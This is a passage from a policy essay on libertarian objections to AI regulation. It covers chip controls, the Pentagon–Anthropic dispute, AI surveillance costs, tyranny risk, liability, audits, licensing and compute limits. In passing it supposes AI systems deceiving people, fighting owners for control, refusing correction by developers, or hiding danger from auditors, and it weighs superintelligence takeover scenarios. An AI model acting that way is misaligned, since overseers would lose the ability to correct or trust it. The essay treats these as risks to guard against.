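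AI chips are more like electricity than uranium, because people use them for nearly everything computers do. A hospital might run its scans on the same kind of chip as a laboratory trying to build a superintelligence. To tell the two apart with confidence, an inspector may have to look at what each is computing, which could include patients' records. One critic of strict controls, who had advised the US government on chip exports, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous work without invading everyone else's privacy. The critic concluded that there probably wasn't one, although some export controls and checks on buyers might still be worthwhile.

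Supporters of controls can reply that inspectors don't have to read anything yet. The most powerful systems need so many chips that developers keep them in enormous buildings, and a rule that applied only to those buildings would leave hospitals and home computers alone. That is a good answer as long as dangerous systems need that much hardware. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut the number by two-thirds each year, it would take about 400 chips after five years and only two after ten. Inspectors who began with a few companies would have to move on to universities and small businesses, and finally to people's homes.

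At that point, controlling chips would amount to the monitoring Huemer describes. To prevent this, a government could also police research into better methods, which would be oppressive in its own way. Or it could let the controls lapse once researchers had learned to build a superintelligence safely. But nobody knows when that will happen, and the officials in charge of the controls would have some say in deciding whether it had.

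If most businesses, newspapers and political campaigns came to depend on AI, an official who could cut off their computing could shut them down without a law against any of them. A president could use this power to try to stay in office past the end of a term. The danger is greatest where courts and legislatures are already losing their ability to restrain the executive, because a leader who takes control of the chips there may never have to give it up.

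### Words that mean whatever the government wants

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, worries about the wording of the laws. In an essay he read aloud for Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a future despot could make them mean anything. He compares putting them into law to handing that despot a "fully loaded bazooka".

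He gives several examples. If a model tells users that the government's tariffs are a mistake, officials could call it deceptive or manipulative and forbid its release. If a model won't help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. AI safety researchers use the term "autonomy risk" for the danger that a system will act against its operators' wishes. Officials could apply the term to any model that refuses a government order because the order is wrong.

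Officials have stretched statutes this way before. After the attacks of 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some might become relevant later. A secret court approved the program, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents describing it.

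Patel would therefore ban particular destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and leave the technology alone. He says governments did this in the Industrial Revolution, when they banned certain weapons without taking over every factory. He would also restrict how the government may use AI. He grants that a company can't easily pay for safety on its own, but he can't think of a regulator that wouldn't be a huge temptation to whoever was in power.

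His proposal fits Huemer's virus better than it fits superintelligence. A law against releasing a virus can deter people who fear prison. But if MIRI is right, building superintelligence is itself the destructive act, so a ban that applies only after someone misuses it would come too late. Vague terms in a law are a good reason to write precise ones, but a precise law can also be oppressive.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

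Patel was writing about a real dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people by itself. The Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025. Dean Ball, who was working for the Trump administration at the time, told the writer Yascha Mounk that the terms were basically the same after the expansion.

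That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin recounts the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable to make decisions about killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about ordinary Americans.

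On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

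Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute at issue.

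On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority saw a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during important military operations. The law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority required no bad motive. It was enough for the two judges that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage", and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

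On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, November 20, 2026). The September ruling stands until the court acts.

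The Pentagon reasonably worried that a supplier might withdraw at a bad moment, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that Lin gave this too little weight. Patel says he would also have refused to use Claude on those terms. If Elon Musk reserved the right to cut off the military's Starlink satellite service during a war he thought unjust, a sensible secretary would look for another supplier. But Patel objects that the government went on to threaten the company's other business. Many libertarians agreed with him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Cato Institute joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and Patel and Ball signed another.

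The case gives Patel's fear about wording some support. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so whether Anthropic counted as a supply chain risk depended partly on how broadly Congress had defined the phrase. Congress passed the 2018 law with foreign equipment in mind, such as parts from the Chinese company Huawei. If officials could use that law against an American company over a contract term, they could do more with a law written to control AI.

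But none of this involved an AI regulator. Hegseth used procurement law and threatened to use a statute meant for steel mills. He would have had the same powers even if Congress had defeated every AI bill. A libertarian who fears that the government will take control of AI therefore has a reason to want an AI law that limits the government.

### Law that people can see coming

Yudkowsky read the same libertarian books as many of his opponents. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he answers the fear of state power by distinguishing arbitrary force from legal force that people can predict and avoid. In a well-run state, he says, violence comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn.

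By this standard, the Pentagon treated Anthropic badly even if the appeals court read the statute correctly. The company had earned a top-secret security clearance after eighteen months of vetting, while the two restrictions were in its contracts. The Pentagon then gave it three days to drop them or be officially labeled a threat to the country. A ban on training runs above a published size would be much easier to predict and obey.

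Predictability has limited value, though, because predictable rules can still be oppressive. Yudkowsky himself mentions a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest and who knows how to stay out of trouble. A permanent tyranny might be very predictable. And a regulator who can change the published limit at will has unchecked power from the start, even if each limit is clear while it lasts.

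The problem is worse for people outside the countries that make the rules. Suppose North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to tell its government that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He wants them to say so plainly in advance, because wars can start when one side misreads a warning. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite language about Poland in 1939 as a sign that it would not fight. Plain warnings may well prevent wars, but North Koreans, who already can't vote out their own government, would still live under a rule made by foreign governments they can't vote out either.

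When supporters of AI regulation sided with Anthropic, Marc Andreessen mocked them for opposing the government control they had always asked for. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for more oversight for years, replied that it matters how the state gets involved, not just whether it does. He argues that someone can support a law that lets a city's fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through.

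That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it shouldn't reassure a libertarian much. The voters who give the fire chief this power don't get to choose every later chief, but they can limit what a corrupt one can do, most simply by handing over less power. So the amount of state control matters even if its form matters more. A city can also sack its fire chief and reopen the streets, but it's much less certain that people could do the same to someone who controlled the world's AI.

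### How a tyranny could become permanent

Past tyrannies have ended when dictators died and their successors quarrelled, foreign armies invaded, or economies failed. Often the people who enforced the ruler's orders stopped doing so. In November 1989, border guards in East Berlin let crowds through the Wall instead of firing on them, and the regime collapsed.

AI could weaken most of these limits. Patel points out that if developers solved alignment in the narrow technical sense of making systems follow somebody's intentions, they would have a perfectly obedient AI. An army of such systems would never refuse to shoot, would need no wages, and could go on carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. If the ruler governed the whole world, no foreign power could invade. Patel hopes that AI systems will have moral convictions and refuse terrible orders, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav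 Petrov broke protocol in 1983 when his instruments wrongly reported five American missiles. But such systems may also refuse a decent government, or their own developers when they try to correct them.

Surveillance is also becoming cheaper. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million, which is one reason no American government has tried it. Patel works out what it would cost to have AI do the watching:

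- The country has about 100 million security cameras. An AI could look at one frame from each of them every ten seconds.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, the units in which such models process data, one camera would produce about 3.2 billion tokens a year.
- Good open models charge about ten cents for a million tokens, so each camera would cost around $315 a year, and all of them together a little over $30 billion.

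Patel adds that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If so, the bill would be about $3 million by 2030. That figure excludes the cost of getting access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops and homeowners. Even so, expense will not protect people's privacy for much longer, and the law may not either. Patel says that under current American law, people have no constitutional protection for data they have shared with a bank, phone company or email provider, and the government can buy that data in bulk.

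### When survival doubles and good futures halve

How much of this danger should people accept for a better chance of survival? In Drake Thomas's example above, regulation gives researchers ten more years, but three quarters of the futures in which people survive end in dictatorship. The table shows all the outcomes.

| | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regulation | 90% | 0% | 10% |
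| With regulation | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Regulation doubles the chance of survival and halves the chance of a good future. To compare the two policies, count extinction as 0, a good future as 1, and permanent tyranny as *v*. Without regulation the expected value is 0.10. With regulation it is

0.05 + 0.15 × *v*

which is more than 0.10 only if *v* is greater than one third. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be no better than extinction should therefore oppose this regulation, even if they are sure that it would save lives.

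The answer also depends on what kind of tyranny people expect. Life in a permanent one-party state that was rich and orderly might be worth more than a third as much as life in a free society, but life in a permanent North Korea probably wouldn't be. If a tyranny could be worse than extinction, *v* would be negative and the case for regulation would be even weaker.

The 75 percent figure, which Thomas chose for illustration, matters even more. If only 40 percent of the surviving futures were tyrannies, regulation would lead to a good future 12 percent of the time. It would then be the better choice even for someone who gave tyranny no value. A libertarian who uses this argument needs a reason to think that the proposed rule would make tyranny very likely. A world government with a monopoly on chips plausibly would, but it is hard to believe that a law making companies publish their safety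 tests would do the same.

Thomas's example also assumes that nobody will set up a tyranny if governments leave AI alone. Many people who worry about superintelligence think this assumption is false.

### Whether doing nothing would keep people free

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, even if developers could control it. Liberal democracy depends on a rough balance of power. Today the most powerful person has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. If one person alone controlled superintelligence, everyone else's civil liberties would last only as long as that person allowed.

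An American military research agency might build the first superintelligence, and the head of the project might decide to keep control of it. The superintelligence could then defeat any soldiers the president sent, and the head of the project could ignore any law Congress passed. Elections could continue, but the winners would be unable to give the head of the project orders.

A private company could do the same. Libertarians usually worry less about companies than about governments, because a company can't tax or imprison anyone and its customers can leave. A superintelligence would remove both protections if it could overpower the police and outcompete every rival. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that if one private protection agency came to dominate a territory, it would become something very like a state. The unelected head of a company with the only superintelligence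 would dominate the whole world.

The East India Company is a partial precedent. By 1803 this London trading company had a private army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. It ruled much of India and collected taxes there for the benefit of its shareholders. The British government took over its powers in 1858, after a great rebellion, but Indians did not gain independence until 1947, which shows that a state may take power from a company without returning it to the people.

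Patel agrees that one dominant private company would be unacceptable. He doesn't expect one, because several companies are closely matched at every stage of the industry. Dozens of developers in rival countries are also competing, which looks more like a messy balance than a monopoly. Great military advantages have also often failed to bring political control, because governing a country takes the cooperation of millions of people, who can refuse it. The United States was vastly stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

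Armies and bureaucracies needed that cooperation because they were made up of people. A superintelligence might run factories, offices and police forces without it, so the history is less reassuring than it looks. Today's number of competitors is also little evidence of what would happen if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that writers on the far future underestimate markets and democratic government, liberal institutions that have survived many crises people expected to destroy them. They believe these institutions together remain the best way to deal with transformative AI. The record is encouraging, but in past crises the institutions had time to adapt, and voters and workers had bargaining power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes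 liberal democracy as a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy, and expects a slow government to be pushed out of it by default. *Liberty by Design* argues that the longer people wait to resist a human tyranny, the harder it will be.

Dickens considers giving everyone their own AI, a remedy that should appeal to libertarians. Developers would first hand out systems that are clever but not superhuman. They would then improve them in steps small enough that all the old systems together could still defeat the new one, and would give each new version to everyone before starting on the next. A developer who kept a new version to itself would lose a fight against everyone else's older systems.

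He gives this plan only a 1 to 10 percent chance of working. If attack is easier than defence, people with bad intentions could also use their own systems to do catastrophic damage, which is the problem Huemer raised. Leaving companies alone would not keep the steps small. Dickens thinks keeping them small would take a binding treaty, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down a country's data centres if it broke the rules. Libertarians fear nearly the same powers in a ban, so he would rather simply pause.

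If Dickens is right, some of the good futures in Thomas's example should be counted as tyranny. The next table keeps the 10 percent chance of survival without regulation but divides it differently. The figures with regulation remain 15 percent tyranny and 5 percent good futures.

| Share of unregulated surviving futures that are tyrannies | Tyranny without regulation | Good future without regulation | Regulation is better if *v* is above |
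|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 1/3 |
| Half | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 7.5% | 2.5% | −1/3 |

In the last row, if humanity survives, dictatorship is as likely without regulation as with it. Regulation then doubles the chances of both a good future and tyranny, so even someone who thinks permanent tyranny is slightly worse than extinction should accept regulation. In the first row, the same person should reject it. Two people can therefore care equally about liberty and agree about the risk of extinction, but disagree about regulation because one expects unregulated companies and governments to share control of a superintelligence and the other expects them to fight until one of them has it all.

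## Which rules take the least liberty for the protection they give?

A law that makes AI companies publish their safety tests and a treaty that lets inspectors shut down data centres are both regulation, but the law requires some paperwork, while the treaty could end a company's business. Someone who thinks the danger justifies coercion therefore still has to decide how much. The objection that the treaty would lead to tyranny is not yet a reason to reject the law on publishing safety tests.

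### The frontier and the proportionality test

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule picture the choice as a graph with liberty on one axis and security on the other. Each possible policy is a point on the graph, and the best points form a frontier, along which nobody can gain security without giving up liberty. A government whose policies fall short of the frontier can add security without taking any liberty. When airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001, passengers became safer and no less free. Holding suspects for years without trial may also have made passengers safer, but it took away the suspects' liberty.

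Posner and Vermeule thought that governments usually stay close to the security-liberty frontier, because officials have little reason to pass up gains in one that don't reduce the other. In an emergency, then, more security nearly always means less liberty, and they wanted judges to let officials decide how much to give up. This argument fits AI badly because the United States had no statute written for frontier models before 2025, so its officials can hardly have run out of ways to add protection while taking little liberty.

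One such rule is to screen DNA orders, so that the companies filling them notice when a customer is assembling a virus. Dean Ball worked on the federal rules for this screening at the White House. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that a buyer can evade a check on sequences of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them. Ball would accept that gap and add other defences, such as intelligence work and monitoring for new diseases. He said that ensuring nobody could ever get through would take "massive government intrusion into private life".

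If three independent checks each stop 95 percent of attackers, only one attacker in 8,000 gets past all three. That would just meet the standard in Huemer's example, where the police could miss no more than one attempt in 7,600, and nobody would have to wear a freedom tag. But someone clever enough to split up a DNA order is probably good at evading other checks too. If attackers who beat one check have an even chance of beating each of the others, one in 80 gets past all three.

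Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test for measures that restrict rights. Once the government has shown a legitimate aim, a judge asks whether the measure would advance that aim, whether a milder measure would do so equally well, and whether the gain is worth the loss of liberty. American strict scrutiny, which Montana's Right to Compute Act resembles, partly overlaps with this test. A ban on open-weight models to prevent biological attacks would fail the proportionality test if DNA screening would prevent just as many attacks, no matter how severe those attacks would be.

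A rights-based libertarian will refuse to ask whether a rule's protection justifies the liberty it takes, since that means weighing some people's rights against other people's safety. But he can still use the rest of the test to reject a rule that doesn't work or is harsher than it needs to be, because the unnecessary coercion protects no one.

A milder rule is usually slightly less effective, so we have to compare each rule with the next mildest one. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent, outside audits would remove 9 percent of that risk, and licensing would remove 10 percent. Licensing would save an expected 8 million lives compared with no regulation but 800,000 compared with audits, and only those 800,000 can justify the extra coercion.

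Here are the main kinds of rule, roughly from the mildest to the strictest:

| Rule | Who it restrains | What triggers it | How much officials can decide | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Companies that cause harm; with insurance, every covered developer | Harm or a near miss | Regulators little, judges and juries a lot | Each case ends with a judgment or settlement |
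| Disclosure duties | Large developers | A company's size, a new model or an accident | Little | The legislature repeals the law or lets it expire |
| Outside audits | Large developers | A new model or a fixed date | Depends on who approves the auditors and sets the standards | As with disclosure |
| Power to block a model | A developer whose model looks dangerous | A finding by an official or a court | A lot, unless a court has the last word | The developer fixes the model, or someone lifts the order |
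| Licensing | Every developer of covered models | The wish to train or release one | A lot, since delay alone stops the developer | Approval, but the next model needs a new one |
| International limit on computing power | Anyone, anywhere, with enough AI chips | A published amount of computing | Little over the limit, potentially a lot over enforcement | The governments involved agree to lift it |

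The ranking of these rules can depend on how they are drafted. A licence that officials must grant or refuse within a month might restrain a company less than the threat of an unpredictable lawsuit.

### Liability and insurance

Libertarians are most comfortable with liability, because it leaves people free to act and makes them pay for the harm they do. Tosin Akintola defended it in Reason on October 9, arguing that existing law applies to AI companies. AI executives had told Axios that they were preparing for public anger over a major cyberattack, which insiders expected within six to twelve months. Australian authorities were pursuing OpenAI because one of its agents had got into a government website, and a nonprofit had sued OpenAI in California under a law against unauthorised access to computers. Akintola wrote that the companies' lack of malice did not excuse negligence.

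Akintola would treat attacks by customers differently. A hacker recently used the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack several South Korean banks, and asked Claude for advice on selling stolen data. Akintola thinks the hacker is to blame and that a "federal power grab" would be the wrong response. This is surely right for ordinary crime, just as nobody sues a carmaker over a getaway car. But blaming the customer doesn't help when an AI system causes harm that no customer intended, and victims can recover little from a hacker who has no money.

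AI companies have far more money than hackers, but they may still be unable to pay for the harm their models cause. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball imagines a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with a model from Anthropic, which he says is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims won the whole company in court, they would recover only 16% of their losses. The owners would lose no more than in an attack that did a sixth of the damage, so they have too little reason to prevent the larger one. If a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of the attack by one in a thousand, it prevents $5 billion of expected damage but saves the owners only $800 million. They won't buy it if they care only about money. Liability gives them even less reason to prevent an extinction, since they would never have to pay for it.

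The economist Robin Hanson suggested a partial remedy in 2023, called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that nobody can control it. Hanson would make the owner of an AI system that harms people pay damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed minimum, *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and *N* is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight, including an AI that improves itself, deceives people on purpose or fights its owners for control. If *M* and *H* are $1 million each, *F* is 2 and five of the signs are present, the owner owes $64 million for a million dollars' worth of harm. Companies would then have a strong reason to avoid small accidents that look like the start of a disaster.

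The law professor Gabriel Weil developed a similar idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let juries award punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. Nobody could collect enough after a catastrophe, so courts would charge developers for the risk beforehand. If there are a thousand near misses for every $5 trillion disaster, an extra $5 billion in damages per near miss would cover the full cost, and a company worth $800 billion could pay that. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that a small company couldn't risk other people's lives and then escape liability through bankruptcy.

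American courts might not uphold such awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If an AI agent escaped and did $1 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 5,000 times the damage. A jury would also have to guess how many near misses there are for each disaster, which is as hard as setting the premium for Soares's apocalypse insurance. And if a superintelligence gave no warning before its first serious attack, there would be no near misses to punish.

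Compulsory insurance would add private inspectors, since insurers want to know what they are covering. But insurers can go bankrupt too. US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of roughly $1 trillion in 2024, about a fifth of the loss in Ball's example. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and since 1957 Congress has capped what they owe beyond it, leaving the public with the rest of the risk.

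Liability also involves more discretion than its libertarian supporters tend to admit. Ball especially dislikes the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how a company designed its algorithms. They would judge the design years later, knowing what went wrong, by a standard such as "reasonable care" that the company could only guess at beforehand. A clear safety rule might better meet Yudkowsky's test of whether people can predict and avoid the law's force.

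### Disclosure duties

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but a year later signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, but nobody can use the law to block a model.

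In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so detailed safety rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. The disclosure these laws require would produce the evidence for better rules later. Amodei cites Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, but concludes that the state should start by collecting some of it.

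Ball similarly opposed SB 1047, then supported SB 53 because reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had impressed him. He told Wiblin that early rules are hard to undo and that we could "lock ourselves into some suboptimal dynamic", for instance by crippling open-source models that might keep a few companies from becoming too powerful. He also expects thresholds based on computing power to become less effective over time, and would rather regulate companies than models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss an equally dangerous model built with less computing power.

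Forced disclosure is still coercion, and a rights-based libertarian can object to it as forced speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided on those grounds with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they dealt with content like hate speech and disinformation. But a company that sells a risky product to the public has a weak claim to hide the risk, even in a society with very few laws, because its customers can't consent to a danger they don't know about.

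The greater weakness is that disclosing a danger doesn't stop a company from going ahead. It could report honestly that its next model had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and then keep training it. Disclosure protects people only if someone can act on it, such as a customer who can leave, an insurer who can raise the premium or an official who can intervene.

### Outside audits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and set up an independent board committee to receive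 the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

In December the administration and the companies agreed that the internal teams and outside auditors must be in place by December 31, and minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing a deadline and no date for finishing an audit.

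On paper, the accord is about as mild an arrangement as a libertarian could ask for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, had already argued in a letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits should be mandatory. The accord may also not have been entirely voluntary. Seven months before Anthropic signed it, the same administration had barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. A company that depends on an official's goodwill may do what he asks even though no law requires it, and it has no statute to appeal to if he asks for too much.

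Whoever pays an auditor can influence the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would repeat the problem by letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

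Governments could answer by licensing the auditors or testing the models themselves, which gives officials more power. Changing how auditors are chosen and paid could improve audits while giving officials less power than that. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and occasionally checked their work. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limits, and the factories polluted less even though the limits stayed the same. Posner and Vermeule thought governments seldom leave this kind of gain unused.

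### The power to stop a model

Four federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. None of them was law on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests the models | How the government can stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised revisions | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overrides those on frontier AI |
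| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | By blocking it, though without binding federal safety standards | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | By refusing to approve its release | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking or halting it under federal safety standards | Keeps them |

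Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. Hashim thinks this makes it far too hard to stop a dangerous model. He also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. That would be understandable after the Pentagon's treatment of the company. A libertarian may see the need to convince a judge as the best thing in the draft, because no single official could ruin a business.

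Another part of the draft is harder to defend on any grounds. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. That omission leaves out the rights of the people a dangerous model might kill.

Court review takes time, which is a problem if a model is already loose. But American judges routinely issue temporary restraining orders, sometimes without hearing the other side, and these normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. A law could let officials halt a model at once on similar terms, with a full hearing before the order ran out, so that they could not keep a company closed on their own authority.

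The draft SAFE AI Act would introduce its powers in a less reassuring order. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim complains that 18 months is far too long when AI is moving so fast. A libertarian might add that the secretary could probably stop a model well before there were federal standards for deciding which models are dangerous.

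Amodei now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI. The government could block a model only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that worsens the other three risks. The law would also need protections against political favouritism. Such a list would prevent some of the abuses Patel fears, though officials could stretch "loss of control" as they could "autonomy risk".

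Expiry dates can also limit such powers, depending on who has to renew them. Congress had to keep renewing the Patriot Act's power to demand business records, and it did so several times before letting the power lapse in 2020, more than eighteen years after the act passed. By contrast, the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, because a president can extend it every year by issuing a short notice. An AI law that expires unless Congress votes for it again is safer than one that the president can renew alone. Time limits can also apply to federal preemption. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

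### Licensing

A company that needs a licence has to wait until officials grant it, so overworked or timid officials can stop the company without ever deciding that its product is dangerous. If officials instead have only the power to block models, the company can go ahead unless they use that power.

American drug law shows the difference. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within a set time, normally 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold. Delays grew, and libertarians have complained about them ever since. Yet thalidomide had stayed off the American market under the old law, largely because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence. Officials could therefore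 stop a dangerous product even when the default favoured the seller, as long as a reviewer examined it carefully.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as the 1962 law does for drugs. A less restrictive version could let a company proceed after 60 days unless the government objected. For ordinary products, that rule is probably better. For a superintelligence, one missed deadline could be fatal, so which rule a person prefers will depend on how likely they think that is. The MONITOR Act's licence would apply only at release, whereas the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally.

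The SAFE AI Act also goes further than licensing particular models. A Commerce Department office could make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Compared with a ban on all training of larger models, these limits would leave most of the industry free, but officials would have to measure how fast capabilities are growing and would have wide discretion in doing so.

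### An international limit on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants a much simpler dividing line. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit, chiefly runaway superintelligence, from powerful systems they can manage. He argues that a prohibition needs a crisp definition and would base it on computing power, which people can count and audit. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the prohibition has to be international.

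Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. They could report their location and connect only to chips on an approved list, which would keep anyone from assembling too large a cluster. They could also meter their use. A developer would get permission for a certain amount of computing, and the chips would stop once it was used up until someone renewed the permission.

The limit itself would leave officials little to interpret, and people with ordinary computers would never notice it. But whoever controls the meter can switch off an AI system by not renewing its permission to run. That power makes chip controls more dangerous and is a good reason to prefer a limit on the size of clusters, if that would work. A treaty could also guarantee renewal to anyone below the limit and give the final decision to a court.

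Few people would call an international limit mild, but the proportionality test forbids it only if a milder rule would work. If MIRI is right about the danger, probably no milder rule would. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, disclosure rules don't stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and an auditor might not recognise a superintelligence that was pretending to be safe. If MIRI is wrong, an international limit is far more than the danger requires. Team Human, a campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, and no such agreement existed in December 2026.

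### Writing the narrow law first

Ball thinks libertarians should help to write some of these rules. He opposes almost every other kind of AI regulation, along with pauses and bans, and he is sceptical of existential risk. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he makes an exception for catastrophic risk, by which he means people doing enormous damage with AI. He gives four reasons:

1. Such attacks would kill and injure a great many people.
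2. Defending the country is a large part of why anyone has a state in the first place.
3. Companies have too little reason to prevent damage that they could never pay for.
4. The national security agencies will step in anyway once they see what AI can do.

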